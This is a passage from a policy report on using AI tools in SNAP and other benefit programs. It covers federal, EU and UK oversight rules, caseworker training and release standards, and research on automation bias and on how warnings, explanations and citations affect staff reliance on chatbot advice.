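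The approval requirement extends beyond machine learning. USDA's reasons for it also refer to software that uses "logic" to flag a case for extra review, so a vendor's assurance that its risk flags are not AI would not be enough to show that approval is unnecessary. MiCARA, Michigan's AI case review assistant, appears to be this kind of software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked the state whether it obtained federal approval, Michigan Public reported.

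To get approval, a state must explain how the tool will affect access to the program, merit staff's duties, security, fairness and privacy, and how its design reduces bias. It must also summarize its procedures for auditing what the tool did in an individual case when a household appeals and for monitoring the tool's accuracy over time. The list does not require the state to train caseworkers on the tool or to measure how accurate they are when they use it, so a state could describe the software well and still know little about the decisions its offices make.

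USDA may soon ask states for more data on bots and non-merit staff. PolicyRisk (2026), a service that summarizes federal notices, describes a January proposal under which reporting would start in the quarter before a pilot and continue for a year after full rollout.

USDA (2024) published a separate AI framework for public benefits in April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had prompted it. According to Ho and colleagues, the framework's only guidance to states on merit staffing was that any AI must comply with the existing requirements.

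### Duties to train and oversee

The most explicit US instructions on training apply to federal agencies, not the states. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. An agency must test such a tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, arrange human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to document that they were doing so. An auditor could ask a federal benefits agency for test results, an impact assessment, evidence of operator training and any waiver it had granted itself.

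State SNAP offices don't have to meet these OMB requirements. Ho and colleagues found that state guidance on AI is often less detailed. New York's policy lists using AI without thorough accuracy testing as an example of unacceptable use, but doesn't mention testing anywhere else. California tells agencies to test models before deployment. It also requires an evaluation after technology contracts above $500,000, but the form only has yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, within budget and up to the contract's standards.

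The European Union's AI Act binds both the companies that supply AI systems and the organizations, public or private, that use them. Three of its articles matter most for caseworkers:

- Article 4 requires suppliers and users to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, taking account of what those staff already know and where they will use the system. It has applied since February 2025.
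- Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.
- Article 26 requires an organization using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

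The EU AI Act classifies as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The Act generally does not cover an ordinary rules engine, because it does not treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI. Before first using a high-risk system, a public agency must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and describe its oversight arrangements in that assessment. To satisfy a regulator, the agency would need the names and training of its overseers, the system's logs, and proof that the overseers had the power to reject a result.

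The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. The same proposal would soften the literacy duty in Article 4. Agencies can check the consolidated text of the Act to see whether either change has been made.

British law has no equivalent of merit staffing. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make a benefit decision as long as an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Data protection law sets the safeguards, and it binds the Department for Work and Pensions and local councils as well as private companies. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision has a significant effect on people, the agency must tell them about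 it, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention when they ask. The limits are tighter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as the health records that disability benefits depend on.

An agency that claims a person was meaningfully involved must be able to support that claim. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has long held that a token check is not enough and that reviewers need the authority and competence to change the outcome. Useful evidence would include how long reviewers spend on a case, what they can see besides the software's result, and how often they override it. A very low override rate proves little by itself, because the system may usually be right or reviewers may not really be checking.

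### The objection that people cannot do what the rules ask

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some bar decisions made by software alone, some stress that staff may depart from the output, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green's first objection is that all of them assume people can spot and correct a system's mistakes, when most of the evidence suggests they cannot do so reliably.

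The second objection is that if the assumption is wrong, a rule that promises human oversight still makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or contested tool, because a person appears to protect the public from the tool's errors. When the tool goes wrong, the caseworker who accepted its output gets the blame, not the officials who bought the tool or the company that built it.

Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias, but a caseworker can be fully aware of it and still follow a wrong suggestion, much as people who know about optical illusions still see them. Green's first objection is weaker where staff can check the output against other records, as the Allegheny hotline workers could. The second holds even where oversight works fairly well, because responsibility for choosing the tool can still shift to the person using it.

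Green argues that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then have a chance to review that justification and evidence, and reject them.

### Measuring staff and software together

Ho and colleagues share much of this criticism. They argue that reviewing only the final step cannot fix faults in the tool's design, reduces the pressure on agencies to buy tools that staff can understand, and only appears to give people individual attention. They also doubt that merit staffing guarantees good decisions. By their figures, states mishandled either the decision or the notice in about 45% of SNAP denials in 2023, and barely half of states meet federal quality standards for unemployment claims.

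Ho and colleagues argue that an agency should measure how often its decisions are wrong, with and without the software, and that the Constitution already supports this. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors that courts weigh when deciding how much protection people are due before the government takes a benefit away: the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. An agency that has never measured its errors cannot know the risk of a wrongful loss or the value of extra safeguards. Ho and colleagues conclude that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process.

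Both automated and manual processes can fail this test. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used its unemployment system to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud, mostly without human review. Blake reports that the state later re-examined 22,000 of these findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud. Missouri's SNAP agency kept its manual process but had so few staff that applicants could not get the required interview, and it denied them for missing it. A federal court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance.

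The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, offers a working model. Auditors began checking the answers on its telephone help line in the 1970s, and the agency built its own testing system in 1988. In 2023, around 90% of its answers on tax law were correct. The IRS also learned how easy it is to measure the wrong thing. In 1989, it piloted software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers, and accuracy appeared to rise by 21%. Government auditors found that nobody had checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, so the improvement could not be credited to it. The Office of Management and Budget refused to fund the project until the IRS had tested further.

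A single error rate can also mislead by combining different kinds of error. Suppose caseworkers get 2,500 of 10,000 cases wrong, with 2,000 households receiving too much and 500 receiving too little or being wrongly refused. With a new tool, the errors fall to 1,500, but 600 are overpayments and 900 leave a household short. The agency makes fewer errors overall, yet the number of households deprived of benefits has nearly doubled. The *Mathews* test is about wrongful loss, so an evaluation meant to satisfy it has to count the two kinds of error separately. A state under pressure to cut its payment error rate may not do this unless someone insists.

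Critics could object that it is unfair to require evaluation only of new software when many offices have never measured their staff's accuracy. Ho and colleagues share this concern because a heavy burden on new tools would protect failing manual systems. They recommend matching the test to the stakes. Software that reads scanned documents may need only an accuracy test and spot checks, while a system that decides cases may need a field experiment and continuous monitoring. They would also let agencies run small pilots without a full evaluation and, if no earlier figures exist, measure staff accuracy at the same time as the tool's. Green's approach requires agencies to prove more in advance.

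Ho and colleagues' most contestable proposal reinterprets the Labor Department's phrase about facts that lead to only one conclusion. They would apply it to any decision that testing shows staff make better with AI than without it. But the handbook's phrase concerns the facts of one claim, whereas a test result is an average over many. A tool can improve the average and still do badly on the case of the claimant who was ill for two days. Ho and colleagues would leave complex cases and appeals to merit staff, which partly addresses this problem if the system can identify the complex cases.

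The law on these points is unsettled. Courts have been reluctant to order agencies to evaluate their tools, and the federal litigation over Michigan's system focused largely on the wording of notices rather than how the system worked. In the state litigation, according to Ho and colleagues, a court found that using an untested automated system violated the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. A lawyer who successfully challenged Arkansas's algorithm for Medicaid home care told Axios that for more than a year and a half no one on the state's staff could explain how it worked.

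Ho and colleagues see purchasing contracts as perhaps the most promising place to start. An agency can award several small trial contracts, compare each product's accuracy with that of its current staff, and set aside part of the budget for independent testing. It can also require the vendor to provide data in a usable form, so that the agency can drop the product if it performs poorly.

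## Training new caseworkers

Federal merit rules mention training only in general terms, so states and counties decide how long it lasts, what it covers and when a new worker may decide a case alone. Most programs combine classes on the benefit rules, practice with the eligibility system and supervised work. Programs differ widely in length and in how they check that a trainee can process a real case correctly.

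### Length and content

Wisconsin sets its minimum training requirements in regulation. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *IM Worker Training* (2024) requires at least 100 hours of initial training for income maintenance (IM) workers, the state's term for caseworkers who handle food and health benefits. They may not make independent eligibility decisions until they finish. The previous version, *IM Worker Training* (2015), has the same wording on these points. It gives new workers six months to complete the training, which must include courses, independent study and "closely supervised practical experience".

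The rule sets no minimum for the supervised part of the hundred hours (two and a half working weeks), so most of the time could go to independent study. To complete the training, a worker must attend every class hour and take part in the activities. The county or tribal agency that employs the worker must devise its own way of testing competence. The personnel file must show the course title, dates, hours, location and trainer, but it need not include a test score or an accuracy rate, so an auditor who looked only at these files could confirm attendance but not competence.

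Wisconsin trained new caseworkers mostly online as of April 2015, according to the state Department of Health Services' *New Worker Training Orientation* (2015). Trainees began with general courses and client registration, then took a separate curriculum for each program they would handle. They had to score at least 80% on a quiz before starting the next curriculum. They also had to pass assessment scenarios, in which they entered the facts of an invented case into the system. The guide encouraged them to practice on extra mock cases in a training copy of the software, where mistakes wouldn't affect anyone's benefits.

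Mock cases teach data entry and the order of the screens, but not how to gather the facts, because the scenario already supplies them. If a scenario states that a parent has a second job paying $500 a month, the trainee practices entering that income but not finding out about it. Mock interviews can fill this gap. States described them, along with other training methods, to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service at listening sessions in August 2023.

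California's counties hire and train their own eligibility workers, and their programs tend to be longer. Contra Costa County tells applicants to expect three months in a classroom, and they must show proficiency there and on the job. El Dorado County's program for Medi-Cal, the state's version of Medicaid, lasts six months, according to the El Dorado County Grand Jury's *HHSA Staffing Challenges Impact Medi-Cal Clients* (2025). County of Humboldt's *Careers in Eligibility* describes a paid induction class of varying length that covers program rules and software. New workers spend a year at the trainee grade before promotion. In Los Angeles County, trainees work under close supervision and learn in class and on the job, according to a job notice on Careers in Government.

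Some training providers teach the rules and the software separately. UC Davis Human Services, for example, offers *CalFresh Boot Camp*, a three-day course on the rules of California's SNAP program that includes discussion of realistic cases. Its *Introduction to Eligibility Programs CalSAWS and Troubleshooting EDBC* gives new hires hands-on practice with the statewide eligibility system, including data entry and reports.

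Separate courses on policy and software are easier to schedule, but some errors involve both subjects. Suppose a worker learns in the policy class to calculate monthly income by multiplying two-weekly pay by 2.15, and so converts $800 to $1,720 by hand. The worker then enters $1,720 and selects "every two weeks", as shown on the pay stub. The software multiplies by 2.15 again and records $3,698 a month. That is over the gross income limit of $2,960 for a family of three, so the system finds an eligible family ineligible. The worker followed the policy lesson correctly and chose the right menu option, but nobody had explained that the software does the conversion.

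Wisconsin Works (W-2), the state's cash aid program, covers both subjects in its follow-up training. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *W-2 New Worker Training Hub* (2026) is a trainer's guide to eight sessions on common trouble spots, including the employment page in the eligibility system, the difference between income and assets, and how to find things in the policy manual. By then, new workers can bring questions from their own work. The program's remaining required courses are due within 12 months of hire, according to the department.

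### How states are changing their training

States have been revising their training since July 2025, when Congress passed the law that will make many of them pay part of SNAP benefit costs. In the spring 2026 survey by APHSA and the Urban Institute, 31 of 39 states (79%) said they were updating training with findings from quality control data, and another seven were considering it. Twenty-nine states (74%) were revising their interview protocols and adding probing questions, and the same number were creating desk aids, policy manuals or groups in which staff share advice.

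States told the USDA Food and Nutrition Service that they had used quality control data to build training sessions around the items with the most dollars in error, such as wages and shelter costs. Some also sent staff short videos or a monthly email about one common error and how to avoid it.

Virginia began monthly online meetings for local workers in September 2025. Records obtained by the Virginia Mercury show that these included refresher training, new rules on verifying household information and lessons from states with low error rates, such as Wisconsin (*Here's what Virginia is doing so far to reduce its SNAP error*, 2026). The state also has a six-month, $1.7 million contract with the consulting firm KPMG for work in local offices, recommendations and training documents.

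A state that changed a few slides and a state that rebuilt its course could both report in the survey that they had updated their training. The survey did not cover whether errors fell afterward, and the listening sessions collected state officials' opinions rather than measurements.

Experienced workers need training too, because the rules keep changing. The 2025 law extended work requirements to more groups, including veterans, homeless people and adults aged 55 to 64. In Alabama Public Radio's *As millions lose food aid nationwide, this SNAP office is doubling up* (2026), a San Diego County call center manager says many of these people already work, so staff now have to establish how many hours. Wisconsin's regulation requires local agencies to train new and experienced workers promptly whenever the state updates its policies or software.

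### Turnover and inexperience

Training helps an agency only if people finish it and stay. In El Dorado County, about half of trainees complete the six months. The county hired 15 people in January 2025, and the grand jury expected them to fill about eight of the 19 open positions. If half of trainees finish, filling all 19 would take about 38 hires, even if no trained worker left in the meantime.

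Some trained workers leave. Neighboring Placer County paid an average of about $12,000 (roughly 25%) more in 2023, and staff in several departments described El Dorado as a training ground for the counties around it. The grand jury found lower turnover in the Tahoe basin, where no other county's office is nearby. This is consistent with people leaving for better pay, but the evidence is limited because the county does not track turnover or exact completion numbers.

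A grand jury in another California county, Shasta, found that vacancies led to excessive overtime, which led to burnout and more vacancies, according to KQMS's *Grand Jury Says County Needs To Hire More Eligibility Workers, Increase Pay*.

Supervisors can be inexperienced too. When Thorn and colleagues interviewed staff in Virginia, one respondent described some offices as full of workers with less than three years in the job, in some cases under supervisors who also had less than three. Local agencies had lost many experienced people during the pandemic, and staff said the state lacked knowledgeable people to train the replacements. States at the USDA listening sessions also reported that they had lost knowledge through high turnover and that new supervisors needed time to learn the program.

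The same interviews show that one-off training loses value when staff turn over. In August 2023, Virginia introduced a tool that checks cases for possible errors and trained eligibility workers with a single presentation on a monthly video call. Staff told the researchers that the session was too general for people who handle cases, and that workers hired later probably did not know the materials existed. By contrast, Wisconsin put instructions for its own review tool in the manual that all new workers use.

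States are trying to hire and keep more staff. Several have raised salaries, and some now advertise jobs statewide instead of in particular counties. In the 2026 survey, 22 of 39 states had increased staffing or were considering it. But 16 states said that having to share benefit costs could lead to a hiring freeze or cut. A state with many errors could therefore end up with less money for the staff it needs to reduce them.

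### Releasing authority in stages

Finishing a course does not show that a person can handle real cases, so some agencies give new workers authority gradually. Wisconsin's eligibility system supports this by letting a supervisor send every case from a particular worker to a second reader. The process for a new worker runs roughly as follows:

1. **Training.** The worker takes the courses, keys in practice cases and does supervised work, but makes no independent decisions on eligibility.
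2. **Full review.** The worker processes real cases, and the system holds each one before payment. As slides from the Wisconsin Department of Health Services (2022) explain, it disables the worker's ability to confirm the benefit until the review is over.
3. **Correction.** The reviewer reads the whole case. If it is correct, the worker can confirm it. If not, either of them fixes the errors, though the worker will probably learn more by doing it.
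4. **Release.** Many agencies stop reviewing every case once at least 85% of the worker's cases are free of errors and have the correct payment amount. The worker's cases then go through the same checks as everyone else's.

Reviewing a new caseworker's cases before benefits go out protects households from mistakes while the worker learns. Thorn and colleagues report that staff found this review useful for training. Its main drawback is the time it takes reviewers, and a case waiting for review still has to meet the 30-day deadline.

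The 85% figure is an agency practice, not part of the state's training regulation, and it measures the share of cases handled correctly, while the payment error rate measures dollars. Suppose two workers each handle 100 families like the one in the earlier example, each due $466 a month, and each worker gets 15 cases wrong. If the first worker's mistake is multiplying two-weekly pay by 2, the overpayments total $645, or 1.4% of the $47,245 paid out (the $46,600 due plus the overpayments). If the second worker's mistake is missing a $500 second job, they total $2,700, or 5.5% of the $49,300 paid out. Both workers are 85% accurate, but the second worker's payment error rate is close to the 6% at which a state may have to start paying. Supervisors should therefore record the dollar value of each error as well as the number of wrong cases.

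### How many cases make 85% reliable

A new worker who gets 17 of the first 20 cases right scores 85%, but that could easily be luck. A supervisor needs to know how many cases to read before the score is a good estimate of the share the worker would get right over a long period.

The standard formula for the sample size is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Here *n* is the number of cases, *p* is the accuracy the supervisor expects to find and *m* is the acceptable margin of error. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With *p* at 0.85 and a margin of 5 percentage points, the calculation is 3.84 × 0.1275 ÷ 0.0025, or about 196 cases. A margin of 10 points requires about 49 cases.

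The table shows how this affects decisions about individual workers, assuming that a worker passes by scoring at least 85% and that each case is an independent test.

| Cases read | Correct cases needed | Likely real accuracy of a worker who just passes | Chance that a 70% accurate worker passes | Chance that an 80% accurate worker passes | Chance that a 90% accurate worker fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
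| 20 | 17 | 64–95% | 11% | 41% | 13% |
| 40 | 34 | 71–93% | 2% | 29% | 10% |
| 100 | 85 | 77–91% | Under 0.1% | 13% | 4% |
| 200 | 170 | 79–89% | Under 0.1% | 4% | 1% |

About 100 cases is a reasonable minimum before ending full review of a new caseworker's work. Twenty are too few, because a worker whose true accuracy is 80% would pass about two times in five. Forty are enough to stop most very weak workers, but not those just below the standard. Measuring a worker's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 200.

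A supervisor can also read fewer cases and require a higher score. Suppose the agency wants no more than a 5% chance of passing someone whose real accuracy is 85% or lower. The worker then has to get 20 of 20 cases right, 38 of 40, or 92 of 100. This protects households better but holds back more good workers.

Reading 100 cases at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours per trainee. An agency that already reviews all of a new worker's cases can collect 100 in about four weeks if the worker completes five a day. An agency that samples ten cases a month for each worker, as Utah did, would need ten months.

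Real reviews also depart from the table's assumptions in several ways, most of which make the score look more reliable than it is:

- **Repeated attempts.** A 70% accurate worker has an 11% chance of passing on one batch of 20 cases, but a 29% chance of passing at least one of three batches. Supervisors should decide in advance how many cases will count.
- **Repeated mistakes.** A worker who misunderstands one rule will get every case involving that rule wrong. A hundred similar cases therefore reveal less than a hundred varied ones.
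- **The mix of cases.** Suppose a worker gets 95% of simple cases right but only 70% of those with earnings, which make up 40% of the caseload. The overall score is exactly 85%. It would be safer to release the simple cases and keep reviewing the others.
- **The reviewer's own accuracy.** If the reviewer misses two in five of the cases with errors, a worker who is 75% accurate will appear to be 85% accurate. This is a serious risk in offices where the supervisors are also new.

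The choice of cases can make a score unfair. In Utah, reviewers gave priority to cases that a risk tool had flagged, which tended to involve larger households with several kinds of income, so workers' performance grades depended on their hardest cases. After complaints from workers and years of low error rates, the state switched to a random sample in 2024. Random samples are better for judging a worker's overall accuracy, though difficult cases are more useful for finding out what to teach next.

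Workers also improve as they learn, so an average that includes their first weeks will understate their current ability. The test should use their most recent cases.

### What retraining can and cannot fix

Some officials and advocates attribute errors mainly to the conditions in which staff work. Gina Plata-Nino of FRAC, an anti-hunger group, told a House subcommittee that common causes include complex rules, varying work schedules, incomplete documents, old computer systems and agency mistakes, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. Alaska blames its 23% error rate in fiscal year 2025, the highest in the country, on complex rules, manual processes and workforce problems, according to KYUK's *Alaska’s persistently high SNAP payment errors top nation for fourth consecutive year* (2026). Staff in Virginia told Thorn and colleagues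 that workers with too many cases rush and miss things.

The explanation is plausible, although these groups all have reasons to point away from staff competence. An agency under pressure over its error rate would rather blame old software than its own training. But Alaska's rate was above 55% in 2022 and 2023, and staff knowledge alone seems unlikely to account for such a large drop in two years. The state's figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

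Lack of knowledge is also a problem. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers without help answered 49% of the SNAP questions correctly. Eligibility workers have more training than those participants, but the result suggests that a few years of working around the program are not enough to learn its harder rules.

The states surveyed in 2026 said that errors came about equally from clients and agencies. Training caseworkers can indirectly reduce client errors. For example, a parent may forget to mention a second job, but a worker who asks "Does anyone in the home do any other work, even occasionally?" may catch the omission. This is a good reason to revise interview questions, as most states are doing, rather than only teach policy. Better questions will not catch a job that the parent starts two months after the interview and does not have to report.

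Retraining is most likely to work when staff have misunderstood a rule, don't know what a field in the software means or don't ask the right question. It is unlikely to help when the rules engine contains a mistake, a database is out of date or staff have no time to read the documents. A short test on the rule workers keep getting wrong can help distinguish these situations. If most of them answer correctly but still make the mistake in real cases, another class on that rule probably won't help.

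Retraining also competes with other improvements. In the 2026 survey, 14 of 38 states said they had paused other systems improvements to concentrate on payment accuracy, and 15 had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time. If outdated software causes many of a state's errors, pausing its replacement to pay for more classes could keep the error rate high. San Diego County instead approved 122 new social service workers as paperwork increased. The county says this helped keep call waits relatively short and most paperwork on time, but it has not reported whether case accuracy improved.

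## Training staff to check and overrule the system

A caseworker can know the benefit rules and the software well and still accept a wrong result. Checking is a separate skill that requires knowing which entries affect the benefit most, where the software tends to fail, how to calculate the benefit independently, and what to do when that result differs from the software's.

### Checking a result by hand

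A SNAP benefit depends mostly on household size, earnings, other income and housing costs. For the parent of two in the earlier example, who should receive $466 a month, the formula implies these rates:

- Each extra dollar of earnings lowers the benefit by 36 cents.
- Each extra dollar of other income, such as child support, lowers it by 45 cents, because the 20% deduction applies only to earnings.
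- Each extra dollar of rent or utilities raises it by 30 cents.

The rates hold while the household's shelter deduction is above zero and below the cap, and they can help a worker find the cause of a discrepancy. If the worker calculates $466 but the screen shows $646, the gap is $180. Dividing that by 0.36 gives $500, so the worker should look for $500 a month in missing earnings. If the screen shows $509, the $43 gap corresponds to about $120 in monthly earnings, which is the difference between multiplying $800 by 2.15 and by 2. A result of $421 could mean that someone recorded the second job as unearned income.

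The worker's own calculation has to start from the pay stubs and the lease. A worker who copies $1,600 of income from the screen will get the same $509 as the system and wrongly conclude that the system is right. Few workers have time to do this calculation for every case, but it makes sense for households with several kinds of income and for any surprising result.

Workers also need an up-to-date list of the system's known faults, with an example of each. For the software described so far, the list would include wage databases that still show past jobs as current, pay schedules that are easy to confuse, and chatbot answers that ignore a client's age or disability.

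### When and how to override

If a rules engine gives a wrong result because of a wrong entry, the worker should correct the entry and run the case again. If every entry is right but the result still differs from the hand calculation, the code may be wrong. The worker should tell a supervisor, because the same fault could affect other households.

Workers should check a result if they have a hunch that it is wrong, but they should not override it on a hunch alone. Before setting aside a database record, they need evidence against it, such as an employer's letter. When the system raises a risk flag, they should check the item it refers to. If a chatbot's answer differs from the policy manual, they should follow the manual. In each case, they should record what the system showed, what evidence contradicts it and which rule applies, so that a reviewer can judge the override later.

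Trainees should practice these steps, not just hear about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. An override that involves an unfamiliar form and a call to an employer takes a lot of effort the first time.

### Warning trainees about failures and letting them experience some

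Researchers disagree about how much training can help. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the original suggestions. The trial shows that the course did not fully protect physicians from the planted errors, but because every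 participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether it helped or whether it made anyone too suspicious of correct advice.

Letting people experience failures worked better than only warning them, at least for one kind of error. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it missed two of ten faults during practice.

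In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid miss something. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the other group overlooked it, presumably because the warned group had also learned from the first miss.

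Seeing the aid miss problems did not help students catch its wrong diagnoses. When it gave one at the end of the session, 74% of students followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. A fifth of those who followed it had looked up all the readings that would have proved it wrong. Bahner and colleagues report the opposite result from an earlier experiment, in which students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid gave no alert.

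Caseworker training should probably include both cases where the system misses information and cases where it relies on wrong information. Someone who has only seen the system miss a second job may start asking about unreported income but still accept an outdated wage record.

The study was small, and the test followed the training on the same day, so the effect may not last. The researchers also did not measure whether students rejected correct diagnoses. Students who had seen misses looked up more information while everything was working (19 readings a minute, compared with 14), so the training increased the time they spent checking.

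### Warnings and confidence signals

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of presenting a chatbot's advice to 400 online participants. The participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of items in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice that was deliberately wrong about half the time, and then answered again.

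One group saw ordinary advice. A second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw colored highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table shows what participants did on the reasoning questions when their first answer differed from the advice.

| | Ordinary advice | Warning | Uncertain words highlighted | Final answer left out |
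|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |

Only the warning improved both figures, and only it significantly improved the balance between them. It worked less well on the jars, where no method clearly improved people's decisions about when to follow the advice. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see constantly.

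The other two methods made people more skeptical of both right and wrong advice. Highlighting raised resistance to wrong advice by 18 points and lowered use of correct advice by 14. At those rates, it leads to more right decisions only if the tool is correct in fewer than about 56% of its disagreements with the user (18 ÷ 32). The threshold for leaving out the answer is about 70%. These thresholds are rough because the drops in use of correct advice could be due to chance. But they suggest that a method that improves decisions when the chatbot is often wrong could worsen them when it is usually right.

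On the reasoning questions, participants also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice, so trainers can't rely on trainees' own sense of how well they are doing.

Telling staff how accurate a tool is might reduce underreliance, and Gosciak and colleagues suggest doing so for caseworker chatbots. They caution that confidence scores may not improve accuracy if people and software make the same mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which physicians learn a chatbot's overall accuracy and then see a color-coded confidence signal for each case.

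### Explanations and citations

An explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. When the answers came with an explanation, agreement rose from 67% to 78% for correct answers and from 78% to 83% for wrong ones.

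Some of the chatbot's explanations contradicted its wrong answers. For example, it answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When the explanation contradicted the answer, 30% of participants got the question right, compared with 17% when the two were consistent. Caseworkers could learn to check whether the figures in an explanation support its conclusion.

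According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that explanations reduce overreliance when verifying the output is easier than doing the task unaided. For example, a caseworker can check a note showing "$800 × 2 = $1,600" against a pay stub more easily than a paragraph about income rules.

In the same experiment, links to sources worked better than explanations. Links without an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Adding an explanation to the links brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 77%. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, although more careful people may be more likely to click.

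Even people who look at the sources can misread them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw an AI tool's answers and judged whether the tool's sources supported them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't.

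More worryingly, when the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support the AI, but only 35% of the time (8 of 23 decisions) if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary citation quality, but a convincing citation seems to make wrong advice much harder to reject.

A benefits chatbot could easily make this kind of error by quoting a real rule that doesn't apply to the client, such as the medical travel deduction for someone who is neither elderly nor disabled. The citation can also be wrong. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) checked 30 AI citations to state labor law and found that 73% were correct. Staff should therefore open the cited passage and check whether it covers the household.

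### Answering before seeing the output

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people overrely on AI less often when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its advice 64% of the time. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so its results don't show how much the order mattered.

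A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), compared physicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own with physicians who saw it after. Both groups made better diagnoses than physicians using conventional resources, so physicians still benefited from the AI's advice when they answered first.

Caseworkers could work out monthly income from the pay stubs before looking at the system's figure, without having to decide the whole case first. This takes a minute or two and covers an important source of error.

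### The Los Angeles chatbot pilot

Training also affects whether staff use a tool at all. The company Nava, whose chatbot inspired the Los Angeles experiment, tested the real chatbot in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County. The chatbot used a selected set of sources to answer questions about benefit programs and linked to those sources.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of the caseworkers who had access to the chatbot used it. Users entered an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. The heaviest users were at sites where staff took an active part in training, the organization kept encouraging them, and colleagues helped one another.

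This does not prove that training caused the heavier use. Sites with rapid intake also used the chatbot more than sites that worked with clients over a long period, and staff who meet new clients every day probably have more questions. Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives other reasons for low use. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed. Others preferred official websites or worried that the answers were out of date, and asked for a visible "last updated" date. Training could help caseworkers remember the tool, but adding a date requires a change to the software.

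Of the respondents, 40% would recommend the chatbot to colleagues, while about 29%, judging by its net promoter score of 11, were unlikely to. The pilot's evidence on whether the chatbot made the work easier was inconclusive, partly because few people answered the final survey. The average accuracy gain of 40% that Nava reports comes from the experiment with prepared suggestions, not from the pilot.

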